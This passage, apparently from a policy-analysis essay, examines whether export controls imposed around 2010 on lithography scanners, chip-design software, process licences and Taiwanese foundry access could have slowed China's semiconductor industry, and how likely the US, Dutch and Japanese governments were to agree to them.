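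Restricting photoresist works faster, because fabs use it up continually. Khan notes that Japan, the main supplier, put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy in July 2019 when it restricted exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea. Chinese suppliers still have less than 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

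### China's own scanners

China was already trying to make its own scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002, with state backing, specifically to build DUV machines. In 2006 the government adopted a science and technology plan through 2020 that included chip manufacturing technology among its major projects. By 2011 SMEE had a prototype of the SSA600, a dry scanner for 90 nm chips, but James reports that it never achieved sustained sales. Ten years later, Khan found no fab using SMEE's scanners for mass production. The company was then promising a 28 nm immersion scanner for 2021 or 2022 that would run at less than a third of the speed of the leading machines. A later claim that a 28 nm scanner was ready was retracted.

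Lack of customers was part of the problem. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese-made scanner in its fab. As long as ASML was willing to sell, a fab that chose SMEE's scanners would have lost yield and speed. But a toolmaker finds most of the faults in its machines by watching them process real wafers, so SMEE could not improve much without a fab willing to take that risk.

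That began to change after the controls tightened. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that came out of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, helped develop an immersion scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025. Huawei finances lithography suppliers and persuades fabs to try their machines, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The scanner reportedly contains projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses are from Zeiss, the scanner does not yet show that China can make the projection optics, which are the hardest part.

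In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. Two days later Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna was founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan from two state-owned shareholders and had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and Hua Hong. Reuters' source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had been delivered and that trials for 28 nm production had started.

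In November SMEE also exhibited new scanners that are moving into volume production, and it claims that more than 90 percent of their key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure means little unless we know whether the rest includes the lens and the laser.

SMIC started making 28 nm chips in 2015 with imported scanners. A Chinese scanner for the same node reached fabs for trials in 2026, 11 years later. If a complete ban had held from 2010 and Chinese toolmakers had worked no faster than they did, SMIC would still be limited to whatever 28 nm chips it could make with its few early scanners. But the toolmakers might well have worked faster, because Chinese fabs would have had no other supplier.

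AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's prototype with ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML needed another eight years to produce a scanner capable of 7 nm, and its customer TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. Counted from 2025, the same intervals give 2033 for a Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm and 2036 for production with it. A second estimate is based on the 27 to 30 years that the industry needed to get from its first DUV machines to 7 nm production. Counted from SMEE's founding or from its first 248 nm scanner, that gives 2032 to 2038.

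These forecasts rest on one company's history, and China has help that ASML lacked, including ASML machines to copy and engineers it has hired away. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicts fully Chinese DUV scanners by 2030. *Lithography War* calls the 2030 date wrong and points out that even Nikon, whose immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, cannot get them into advanced fabs.

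### The EUV prototype

China's EUV effort is younger. According to Reuters, a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. It nearly fills a factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML.

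In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source that produces 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's customers started volume production with about 250 watts. A weaker source slows the scanner because each exposure has to last longer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found experts doubtful that China could build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

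A working prototype is an early stage. ASML had one in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV scanners came in 2019. AI Futures Project likens the Shenzhen machine to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 or 2008, which puts commercial production in China between 2037 and 2039. By its estimate, China is 17 to 19 years behind in both kinds of scanner. SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, in 2011, came 20 years after ASML's. Chinese toolmakers have therefore barely narrowed the gap in lithography, while SMIC has stayed within a few years of the leading chipmakers by importing its scanners.

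### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies have done better with other machines. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, or AMEC, was one of the two toolmakers with machines on trial in 2008. By 2021 Khan described its etching tools as advanced and thought China's best prospects lay outside lithography. By McGuire's figures, Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020.

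This progress is uneven, and a fab needs every kind of machine. In November 2025 McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a node that dates from 2004. Aishengna's scanners may soon make more advanced chips possible, if the trials succeed and the other machines are good enough. Around 2010 China had no lithography supplier, so an all-Chinese fab was not possible even at 90 nm.

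Withholding etching and deposition tools would also have limited what Chinese fabs could do with their scanners. Multiple patterning replaces a finer exposure with extra films and etching, so a fab without precise tools for those steps cannot use an immersion scanner to full effect. The United States had real leverage over these tools, though American controls alone would have redirected many orders to Tokyo Electron.

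Inspection equipment was probably the strongest purely American chokepoint. The Californian company KLA led the market, and McGuire reports that American and allied companies still supply all of the world's advanced inspection and measurement tools. Without these tools, a fab can still print and etch wafers, but its engineers struggle to find out which of several hundred steps is ruining the chips. SMIC's trouble in those years was learning to run new processes at a good yield, so losing KLA's machines could have hurt it badly even if it had ASML's scanners. But some substitutes existed in Japan and Israel, and Khan lists both among the countries that might have to join a ban, depending on the tool.

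## What would withholding design software, process licences and overseas manufacturing have stopped?

In the 2010s, Chinese companies could either make advanced chips at home with foreign machines or design them at home and pay a foundry in Taiwan to make them. A ban on selling machines to China would have blocked only the first option, and the second gave them advanced chips sooner. The table compares SMIC's best process with the best process TSMC used to make phone processors for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit.

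| Year | SMIC's best volume process | TSMC's best process for HiSilicon |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| 2014 | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| 2015 | 28 nm | 16 nm |
| 2017 | 28 nm | 10 nm |
| 2018 | 28 nm | 7 nm |
| 2020 | 14 nm | 5 nm |

To close the second route, the United States would have had to withhold design software or stop foreign foundries from serving Chinese customers. The October 2022 rule restricted foreign foundries only from making AI processors, chips for supercomputers and chips for 28 listed companies. Similar controls imposed a decade earlier would have left ordinary phone-chip designers free to use TSMC. Stopping them would have required a rule closer to the one the United States imposed on Huawei in 2020.

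### What the software does

Engineers start by describing in code what the chip should do. They simulate the code to find mistakes, and a synthesis program translates it into a network of logic gates, which are small standard circuits of a few transistors each. Other programs place the gates on the chip and draw the wires between them. One program then adds up the delay along each path, another looks for shapes the foundry cannot print, and a third checks that the layout still matches the original logic. Finally, the engineers send the foundry a file that describes every shape on every layer, for making the photomasks. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans, 2022) counts more than 40 steps in all.

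These checks depend on accurate data from the foundry. For each process, the foundry supplies a design kit that gives the geometric rules and describes the electrical behaviour of the transistors and wires. Suppose a chip runs at 2 GHz, so a signal has 500 picoseconds to get from one storage element to the next. If the gates on a path take 360 picoseconds and the wires take 120, the signal arrives in time. If the real wires are 25 percent slower than the kit predicts, the signal takes 510 picoseconds and the chip fails at 2 GHz. The designers may not find out until months later, after paying for the photomasks.

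Fabs also need this kind of software to calculate the photomask corrections that let a scanner print close to its resolution limit, so a broad software ban would also have hurt SMIC's manufacturing.

### Why three companies dominate

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA had 74 percent of the world market for chip design software in 2024, according to the research firm TrendForce. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their share above 85 percent, counting a simulation company that Synopsys has since bought. Kleinhans found that only these three cover the whole design process for every type of chip. Design software companies typically spend more than 35 percent of their revenue on research, which is hard to sustain without many customers. Engineers also dislike learning new programs, and foundries have reason to prefer a few large suppliers because they have to work with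 each one to model every new process accurately.

In 2010 all three companies were American. Siemens didn't buy the third, then called Mentor Graphics, until 2017. The US-only early package would therefore have achieved almost as much as the full one for design software, but very little for lithography.

### Copying the software

Software is much easier to copy than a scanner. Suppliers protect it with licence keys, which stop some users. In its order against Cadence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that customers whose accounts Cadence had terminated still downloaded software but lacked the keys to unlock most of it.

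Determined users can get around the keys. American suppliers have been unable to renew Huawei's licences or send it updates since 2020, yet Huawei released a new 7 nm phone processor in 2023. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, industry officials thought Huawei had most likely used pirated American software. The analyst Dan Hutcheson told DIGITIMES that Huawei might instead have made major progress on its own software. Piracy seems likelier, at least for most of the work, because Huawei announced tools for 14 nm only in March 2023, five months before the phone went on sale, and a processor takes much longer than that to design.

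A supplier's staff can also undermine a ban. The United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015, and Cadence's export control officer told employees the same day. But according to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed design hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals. BIS counted 56 violations involving the university between 2015 and 2020.

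Pirated software becomes less useful as foundries revise their design kits and suppliers update their programs to match. Under a ban from 2010, Chinese designers would have kept programs good enough for 40 nm and perhaps 28 nm. The 16/14 nm node would have been harder, since its upright transistors needed new electrical models. Designers would have had to keep stealing newer versions or write the missing parts themselves. A software ban alone would probably have slowed advanced design and made it less reliable, but not stopped it.

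### The Panda system

China has built chip-design software under restrictions before. According to a story often told in the Chinese industry, Western governments refused to sell such software in the 1980s, Chinese engineers built their own, called Panda, and foreign companies drove it out of the market once the restrictions eased.

The first half of the story is partly right. *An overview of computing and related activities in China (PRC)*, written after a visit in June 1991, lists American and European trade restrictions among the problems of China's high-tech industries. According to an article translated by the American government service JPRS (1992), 120 engineers from 16 organisations, led by the Beijing Integrated Circuit Design Center, spent four years on Panda and wrote 1.8 million lines of code. Panda passed a national appraisal in January 1992. Peking University's *Wang Yangyuan*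 (2019) credits Wang, who later helped to found SMIC, with driving the development of China's first large chip-design system, presumably Panda.

But the engineers still had foreign help. Panda ran on American workstations from Sun and Hewlett-Packard. According to another JPRS translation (1992), of a November 1991 article, the electronics industry had hired foreign experts as chief designers for its chip-design software, which was then in testing. The timing suggests that this software was Panda. Most Chinese users of design software, across all industries, were already buying it abroad, according to the same article.

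Panda was also far behind when it appeared. It could handle chips with up to 100,000 transistors. Intel's 286 processor had more than that in 1982, and its 486 had 1.2 million in 1989.

Foreign software did win the Chinese market. *CAD In China* (1995), by Yang and Gong, officials at the electronics ministry, reported that Panda had a little over 20 users, who had designed several chips with it. Foreign companies then supplied 80 percent of design products for workstations and larger computers across all industries. By 2004 a Shanghai design centre founded by China's science ministry was basing its recommended method on Cadence's software, according to *Shanghai Research Center for Integrated Circuit Design and Cadence Introduce New CPU/DSP* (2004).

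Panda probably would not have kept up even without this competition. According to the November 1991 article, the problems were domestic. Turning laboratory software into a reliable product took a lot of labour and money, and developers earned little because software was cheap and had no copyright protection. Still, Panda suggests that a determined state can have working software within about four years of starting if it accepts being roughly a decade behind. Repeating this in 2010 would have been harder, because chips had grown to more than a billion transistors and the leading suppliers had far more engineers.

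### The controls since 2020

The first of three US restrictions on design software cut off Huawei in 2020. The second, in August 2022, required licences for software used to design gate-all-around transistors, in which the controlling electrode surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers need these transistors at about 3 nm and below. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on this control in December 2021. No Chinese fab could make such transistors, so the rule mainly affected Chinese designers who hoped to have their chips made by TSMC or Samsung. Kleinhans thought the rule would most likely be enough to curb China's progress in chip design.

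The third step, in late May 2025, covered the whole country, but The Wire China reports that it lasted little more than a month. Chinese customers could keep using programs they had licensed. They had limited access to support and would have lost updates when their contracts ended, according to TechNode's *China's EDA tool restrictions* (2025). TrendForce's *China’s UniVista Reportedly Offers Free EDA Trials as U.S. Tightens Curbs* (2025) reports that the Shanghai company UniVista offered free trials of its own programs within days. We can learn little from such a short ban about the effects of a permanent one, which would have started to harm customers as contracts ran out and new processes arrived.

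Chinese suppliers have gained market share since 2019, mostly in less advanced work. According to TechNode, the three leaders' share of Chinese sales fell from over 90 percent in 2019 to around 80 percent in 2025. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, was founded in 2009. Kleinhans found that in 2022 it had 687 employees, against more than 16,000 at Synopsys, and offered a complete set of programs only for analogue chips. It hoped to have one for the most advanced logic chips by 2030. Its chairman said in early 2023 that Chinese commercial software covered 70 percent of the design process, according to DIGITIMES. Even at 70 percent, a designer still needs foreign software for the rest.

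Empyrean's revenue grew 26.6 percent in 2023 to about one billion yuan ($138 million), giving it about 5 percent of the Chinese market, Notebookcheck reports. The United States blacklisted the company in December 2024, and the company's largest state-owned shareholder took control a week later, according to TrendForce's *China’s EDA Giant Empyrean Technology Shifts Control to State-Owned Company* (2024). By 2025 Empyrean was spending 73 percent of its revenue on research, and in April 2026 DIGITIMES reported that Empyrean's profits were falling.

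Chinese design software companies such as Empyrean also depend on Chinese foundries. Kleinhans expects domestic foundries to be more willing than foreign ones to help these companies model new processes. If an early tool ban had held SMIC near 65 nm, Empyrean would have had no advanced Chinese process to write software for, and would have needed help from TSMC or Samsung.

### How SMIC learned its processes

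A foundry needs to know how to run its machines, and SMIC bought some of this knowledge. It made memory chips using processes supplied by the German company Infineon and then by Qimonda, the memory business Infineon spun off in 2006. This taught SMIC's engineers to run demanding production lines, though memory processes differ from those for logic chips. The licence SMIC took from IBM in December 2007 was more relevant because it covered 45 nm logic.

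The early packages would have come too late to prevent either deal. They could have stopped IBM from giving further help, and SMIC was still struggling to turn the licence into production until about 2012.

They would have done more damage at the next two nodes, 28 nm and 14 nm. SMIC's first important customer at 28 nm was the American company Qualcomm, which agreed in 2014 to have SMIC make some of its phone processors and helped it improve the process. In 2015 SMIC set up a company to develop its 14 nm process with Qualcomm, Huawei and IMEC, a Belgian research centre that most leading chipmakers work with. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC later also planned to work with IMEC on EUV, until the Dutch government withheld the machines. A US-only ban would have removed Qualcomm from these projects, but keeping IMEC out would probably have required Belgian cooperation.

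SMIC also hired people who already knew how to do the work. Its founder, Richard Chang, had run a Taiwanese foundry until TSMC bought it in 2000, and TSMC accused SMIC of luring away more than 100 of its employees. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) names former TSMC engineers as one reason SMIC could reach 7 nm. According to CSIS, SMIC received significant technical advice from abroad even after October 2022, though by then only from people who were not American.

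Recruitment may well have mattered more than licences. SMIC had licensed IBM's 45 nm process and still started production about three years late, whereas it started making 14 nm chips two years after hiring Liang Mong-song. Two cases are weak evidence, and SMIC had more money by the time of the second. But if engineers were scarcer than licensed technology, American controls could have done little, since most of the engineers recruited were Taiwanese and Taiwan's government would have had to stop them from leaving.

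### Huawei's route through Taiwan

In 2010 HiSilicon was six years old, and its first phone processor, released in 2009, had sold poorly. CSIS notes that by late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with 7 nm processors. Both designed the processors themselves and had TSMC make them.

This arrangement continued after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American firms could still sell Huawei many chips that they made outside the United States. HiSilicon still designed chips with American software, and TSMC still made them on American machines. CSIS's sources said that American chip companies were losing sales mainly because Huawei was replacing their products with its own. In May 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from making HiSilicon's designs, and in August it extended the ban to other companies'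 chips made with American technology. Huawei built up a huge stock in the months in between.

Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 percent in 2021. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it expected to sell 30 million that year. These figures overstate the damage somewhat, because Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand in the meantime, but it sold Honor largely to save its remaining chips for more important products.

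### Losing TSMC around 2010

The same cut-off ten years earlier would have cost Huawei much less money at first. It sold only about 3 million smartphones in 2010 and earned most of its revenue from network equipment. It could have bought phone processors from Qualcomm or Taiwan's MediaTek, unless the ban covered those too. Much of Huawei's later phone business might have survived, but with phones more like its rivals'.

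The loss of design skill would have been larger. CSIS judged HiSilicon's 2023 processor at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7 nm era, so three years without TSMC had done its designers little visible harm. But by 2020 they had already designed chips for every major node from 40 nm to 5 nm, and had learned from the manufactured chips each time. A team confined to SMIC's processes from 2010 could not have practised on anything more advanced than 28 nm before late 2019. SMIC would have suffered as well, because the designers who gave it a 7 nm phone processor to make in 2023 had learned to design for that node using TSMC's process.

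But SMIC would have gained customers. In 2019 Huawei accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's sales, or nearly $5 billion, while SMIC's entire revenue was about $3 billion. Patel and colleagues estimate that the ban removed 190 million Huawei processors a year from the market. If each measured 90 square millimetres and 80 percent worked, a wafer would give about 570 good chips. Huawei would then have needed some 28,000 wafers a month, about four times SMIC's estimated output at 28 nm in early 2020.

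SMIC could not have won all of that business, because Huawei's phones sold well partly thanks to TSMC's processes. But even a fraction would have given SMIC money and practice at the nodes where it was short of both. After Chinese designers began to worry about American controls, SMIC did come to rely more on domestic customers, whose share of its revenue rose from under half in early 2016 to almost 70 percent in early 2022, according to Kleinhans.

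The effect on SMIC therefore depends on whether it could still have bought machines. If the United States had closed only the route through Taiwan, it would have set back Chinese chip design by years but might have sped up Chinese manufacturing. If it had imposed the full early package as well as a Huawei-style rule, Chinese designers would have taken their orders to SMIC, but SMIC could not have bought the scanners needed to fill them.

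## Could the United States have imposed such controls around 2010, and would its allies have joined?

Keeping immersion scanners out of China would have required at least three governments to agree. In 2010 the American government had most of the legal powers it needed for its own part, but it was trying to loosen export controls, and its allies had shown little interest in restricting China's purchases of chipmaking tools.

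### Legal powers

In 2010 the United States used emergency powers to control exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Congress had let the Export Administration Act of 1979, which covered these goods, lapse for the last time in August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. This arrangement lasted from 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

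This was an unusual basis for a permanent system, but it worked. The Commerce Department used it to issue the tool licences that GAO examined for fiscal 2002 to 2007, and to put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015. A president could have used the same powers in 2010 to refuse sales of American tools to Chinese fabs.

Toolmakers' one good argument against a US-only ban would have been that Chinese buyers could get comparable machines from other countries, for example from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Since 1969 Congress has told officials to consider whether such alternatives exist, and an exporter who proves that they do may get a license refusal reversed. But the 1969 law also let the president control such goods anyway if he told Congress why, so a determined government would probably have gone ahead despite the embarrassment.

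The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president broad powers over exports with no expiry date. Concern about technology reaching China was one of the main motives for the act, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. The act gave export controls a firmer legal basis, but the United States could have banned exports of American chipmaking tools earlier without it.

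### Reaching goods made abroad

Stopping TSMC from making chips for Huawei would have required a bigger change to the rules. The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 but was narrow for most of its history. In 2010, it covered a foreign-made product only if the product was on the national security control list and bound for a country such as China. The product also had to be made directly with American technology or software controlled for national security reasons, or in a plant built with such technology. An ordinary phone processor was not on the list, so the rule did not apply to it, whatever machines TSMC used.

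Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022) gives the dates of the main changes up to 2020.

| Date | Foreign-made goods that the rule covers |
|---|---|
| 1959, revised 1996 | Goods on the national security list, made with similarly controlled American technology |
| October 2013 | Adds certain military items |
| November 2014 | Adds certain satellite and space items |
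| May and August 2020 | Adds almost anything made with listed American technology, software or equipment, if Huawei is involved |
| October 2022 | Adds AI processors for China, and goods for Chinese supercomputers and 28 listed companies |

The change in 2020 was the radical one, because the licence requirement no longer depended on what the product was. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) required a foundry to get a licence if it used American equipment to make a chip that Huawei had designed and knew that the chip was going to Huawei. The rule also covered equipment made outside the United States if its maker had used certain American technology or software. Until 14 September, foundries could still deliver chips that were already in production.

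The Obama administration could probably have written a similar rule. It extended the existing rule in 2013 and 2014 while the old export control law was lapsed, so emergency powers were evidently enough. The regulations had also referred since 1964 to a "major component" of a foreign plant without defining the term, so officials could have read it to include the American machines in TSMC's fabs.

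Critics would have called this illegal, as they do now. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, argues that the newer versions of the rule conflict with international law and may exceed the 2018 act, which tells the government to limit the controls it imposes alone. Her example is a European carmaker that may not sell a sedan to certain listed companies, even if no American ever touched the car. But she thinks a lawsuit would probably fail once the government invoked national security, and there is little reason to think courts would have been more willing to rule against the government in 2010.

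### What Washington wanted

A ban on chip technology, one of America's most competitive exports, would have gone against American trade policy around 2010. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system. The resulting reform moved less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible one, and eased their export to allies. It did little for China, since officials still refused to allow such exports to countries under an American arms embargo. But Chinese civilian buyers were already benefiting from the trusted-customer programme of 2007, and in January 2010 Obama set a goal of doubling American exports within five years.

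Defense Secretary Robert Gates publicly backed the reform, although his department had resisted in 2002. In *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, a review of two histories of American policy, Alter (2025) calls this agreement between the departments of Commerce, State and Defense unusual, and thinks Gates's support made it much harder for hawks in Congress to object.

One of the books Alter reviews is *Trading with the Enemy*, Hugo Meijer's history of American controls on military-related technology for China. Meijer distinguishes a "Run Faster" coalition from the "Control Hawks". The first group believed that the United States would keep its military lead by innovating faster, and that looser export controls would help because sales to China would sustain the companies that did the innovating.

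*Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (Meijer, 2016) summarises a book that draws on 199 interviews in the United States, China and France. Meijer concludes that containing China technologically had become hopeless. Multilateral controls had weakened, commercial technology had spread worldwide, China could make more of its own, and American companies with business in China were pressing for looser rules.

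This is good evidence of how the problem looked at the time, but it fits chipmaking tools less well than military technology in general. Only ASML and Nikon, for example, made immersion lithography machines. The domestic pressure was real, but a government that thought the danger was great enough could overcome it.

Few people saw a strong case for such controls around 2010. The AI argument for controlling chips did not yet exist, and the older military argument was weak for advanced nodes. GAO pointed out in 2002 that the avionics of the F-22, the newest American fighter, relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations older than what China could already make. That made it hard to argue that Chinese missiles needed advanced chips.

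Supercomputers were a better argument for controls. In November 2010 the Tianhe-1A, built by China's National University of Defense Technology with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, topped the list of the world's fastest computers. The American government took more than four years to put the university on the Entity List, and did not restrict chipmaking tools in response.

By 2014, American officials had followed China's military build-up for years, but they mostly did not see commercial chipmaking as the place to respond. A Japanese commentary, *Sino-American Friction and the Threat to the Global Semiconductor Industry*, goes too far when it claims that the United States was unconcerned about China's military until 2014 or 2015, although Japan had raised the subject several times.

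### What the allies would have said

GAO found that no other Wassenaar member worried about China's purchases of chipmaking tools, which is the best evidence on allied attitudes before 2010. American, European and Japanese officials were then licensing tools for China that were at least two generations more advanced than the threshold on the common control list. Half of the changes that members made to the lists of tools and materials from 1997 to 2000 loosened controls, and a third added new ones.

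There seems to be no similar survey for 2010, and the evidence from that year is mixed. Taiwan was moving closer to Beijing. It relaxed its limits on chip companies' investments in China and signed a trade agreement with Beijing in June. Japan's relations with China, however, were getting worse. After Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands in September, China reportedly held back shipments of rare earths, which Japanese manufacturers depended on. The episode gave Japan a reason to want leverage over China, but it also showed how China might retaliate.

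The negotiations before the 2023 controls give some idea of how long an agreement might have taken. Rasser and Wolf write that American officials raised the subject with the Dutch and Japanese governments as soon as President Biden took office in January 2021. The resulting controls took effect in July and September 2023, about two and a half years later. Even then, neither government named China as the target, according to an interview in War on the Rocks.

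Rasser and Wolf thought that the Dutch government hesitated partly because the threat was so indirect. Washington was asking it to restrict chipmaking tools because some of the chips go into computers that help to design weapons, but nearly all of them went into commercial products. Japan was more sympathetic but had no incentive to move before the Dutch. Asking either country to stop its own citizens from servicing machines in China seemed "a bridge too far".

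*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom and the current controls, gives a more general reason for such reluctance. The United States has more at stake than its allies in the military rivalry with China, while the allies have more at stake in trade. Trade with China was smaller in 2010, but China was also seen as less of a threat.

If talks had started at the beginning of 2010 and taken just as long, the allied controls would have arrived in the second half of 2012, around the time SMIC started making 40 nm chips. Chinese fabs would have had more than two years to order scanners before then. SMIC could not have afforded many by itself, but the Chinese government could have paid for them, and even five or ten extra scanners would have supported a lot of 28 nm production.

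### American parts in Dutch machines

The United States might have been able to restrict allied companies' sales without their governments' agreement. Its export rules cover a foreign-made machine bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the machine's value. ASML's scanners contained American parts, including Cymer's lasers and modules from a Connecticut plant that ASML had bought in 2001.

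The American share of a 2010 scanner's value was probably well below the 25 percent threshold, though no published breakdown seems to exist. In a $50 million scanner, the American parts would have had to be worth more than $12.5 million to exceed it. The laser cost only a fraction of that, and the most valuable component, the lens, came from Zeiss in Germany. The Commerce Department reportedly audited one of ASML's EUV machines around 2018 and found that its American share was also below 25 percent.

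Washington could have lowered the threshold, or told Cymer to stop supplying ASML unless ASML stopped selling to China. Either threat would have been serious, because ASML could not have quickly replaced its main laser supplier. But carrying it out would also have hurt American and allied chipmakers such as Intel and Samsung, which needed ASML's scanners too. ASML would also have had a strong reason to buy more lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan. The United States has been cautious about such methods even recently, exempting the Netherlands and Japan when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024.

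Ordinary diplomatic pressure had a better record. In 2005 the European Union shelved a plan, backed by France and Germany, to lift its arms embargo on China, after the Bush administration objected and members of Congress threatened to restrict defence cooperation. So the United States could influence European exports to China when it cared enough. But that embargo covered weapons, and the Europeans had imposed it themselves in 1989. Persuading them to ban profitable sales of factory equipment would have been harder.

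### The cost to the toolmakers

American companies would have fought a ban. Applied Materials, the world's largest maker of chipmaking tools, told GAO in 2002 that it expected 20 percent of its revenue over the next decade to come from China. Intel opened a large fab in Dalian, China, in October 2010. A ban would also have come at a bad time for toolmakers, because worldwide sales of chipmaking tools had fallen by almost half in 2009.

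Their best argument would have been that lost sales mean less research, so a ban meant to preserve the American lead might shrink it. *Decoupling Risks*, a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours keeping chip controls to a minimum, estimates the possible loss. In 2024 American chip companies sold about $77 billion worth of chips in China and spent 17.7 percent of their total revenue on research. If they lost all their Chinese sales and kept spending the same share of revenue on research, their research budgets would fall by about $14 billion, or nearly a quarter.

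That scenario is far more drastic than any of the early packages. In ITIF's mildest scenario, American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue and cut research by only about $1 billion. The model also assumes that foreign competitors win all the lost sales and that American companies find no other customers. It covers chips but not the tools used to make them, so it doesn't directly estimate the cost of a tool ban.

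Evidence from the actual controls partly supports the argument. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that American suppliers hit by the controls dropped Chinese customers and did not replace them. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and they lost a combined $130 billion in market value. But their capital spending held steady, so companies evidently do not cut every long-term investment as soon as sales fall. This does not refute ITIF, because research spending may still have fallen.

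The toolmakers lost little at first. American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, perhaps because Chinese fabs bought more of the older tools that remained legal. Rasser and Wolf suggested that new fabs in the United States could make up for the Dutch toolmakers' lost sales in China.

A ban in 2010 would have cost much less at the start because China was buying less. Even in 2014, American tool exports to China were only $1.4 billion. If toolmakers spend 15 percent of their revenue on research, losing all those sales would have cut research by about $210 million a year, compared with about $1 billion at the 2021 level. Applied Materials alone spent more than $1 billion on research in 2010. A ban limited to advanced tools would have cost even less.

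An early ban would have deprived the companies of sales growth in China, as they would have argued, but companies that had never depended on Chinese sales would not have had to shrink without them. American companies would have had a stronger complaint about US-only controls, because Tokyo Electron could have used its profits from the orders they lost to compete with them in other markets.

### How different would 2010 have had to be?

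A determined president could have used emergency powers to stop sales of American tools almost immediately, including KLA's inspection machines, which were hard to replace. Both makers of immersion scanners were based in countries that relied on the United States for their defence. China's market was small enough for Congress to compensate the companies that lost it. A year of American tool exports to China at the 2014 level was worth less than 3 percent of the $52.7 billion that Congress set aside for the chip industry in 2022. The rare-earth dispute and the Tianhe-1A supercomputer, which came within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2010, could have provided a public justification.

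But both of those things happened, and the government did not draw that conclusion. By 2021 American officials could point to Huawei and to China's use of AI for surveillance and weapons, and the Dutch had already agreed to withhold EUV. Getting allied controls still took two and a half years, and they were narrower than the American ones. In 2010 American officials would have had to ask allies for more with much weaker arguments, while their own defence secretary was saying in public that the United States controlled too many exports.

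The US-only early package would have required only Washington to change its mind, which is unlikely but imaginable. The full early package would have required Washington, The Hague and Tokyo to change their minds at about the same time, and probably would have taken a major crisis, such as a military confrontation over Taiwan. The enforced two-generation limit was the most realistic of the three, because American officials already had the goal and a licensing system that covered lithography tools. They could have written the limit down and refused more licences without a new law. But it would not have kept immersion scanners out of China unless the Dutch and Japanese had adopted the same limit.

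## Would an earlier cut-off have made China build its own tools sooner?

If supplier countries had cut China off around 2010, its fabs would have had to buy Chinese machines or do without. Many critics of export controls think China's toolmakers needed that pressure. If they are right, an early ban would have hurt the fabs at first but might have left China with better tools of its own by now.

### The backfire argument

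Fab managers have good reason to avoid Chinese machines, since one bad tool can ruin wafers that have already gone through hundreds of steps. A new toolmaker therefore struggles to find a working fab where it can discover its machine's faults, so the machine stays unreliable and fabs keep avoiding it. Subsidizing the toolmaker does little to help, because the fab still bears the risk. A ban changes the manager's choice because the better foreign machine is no longer for sale.

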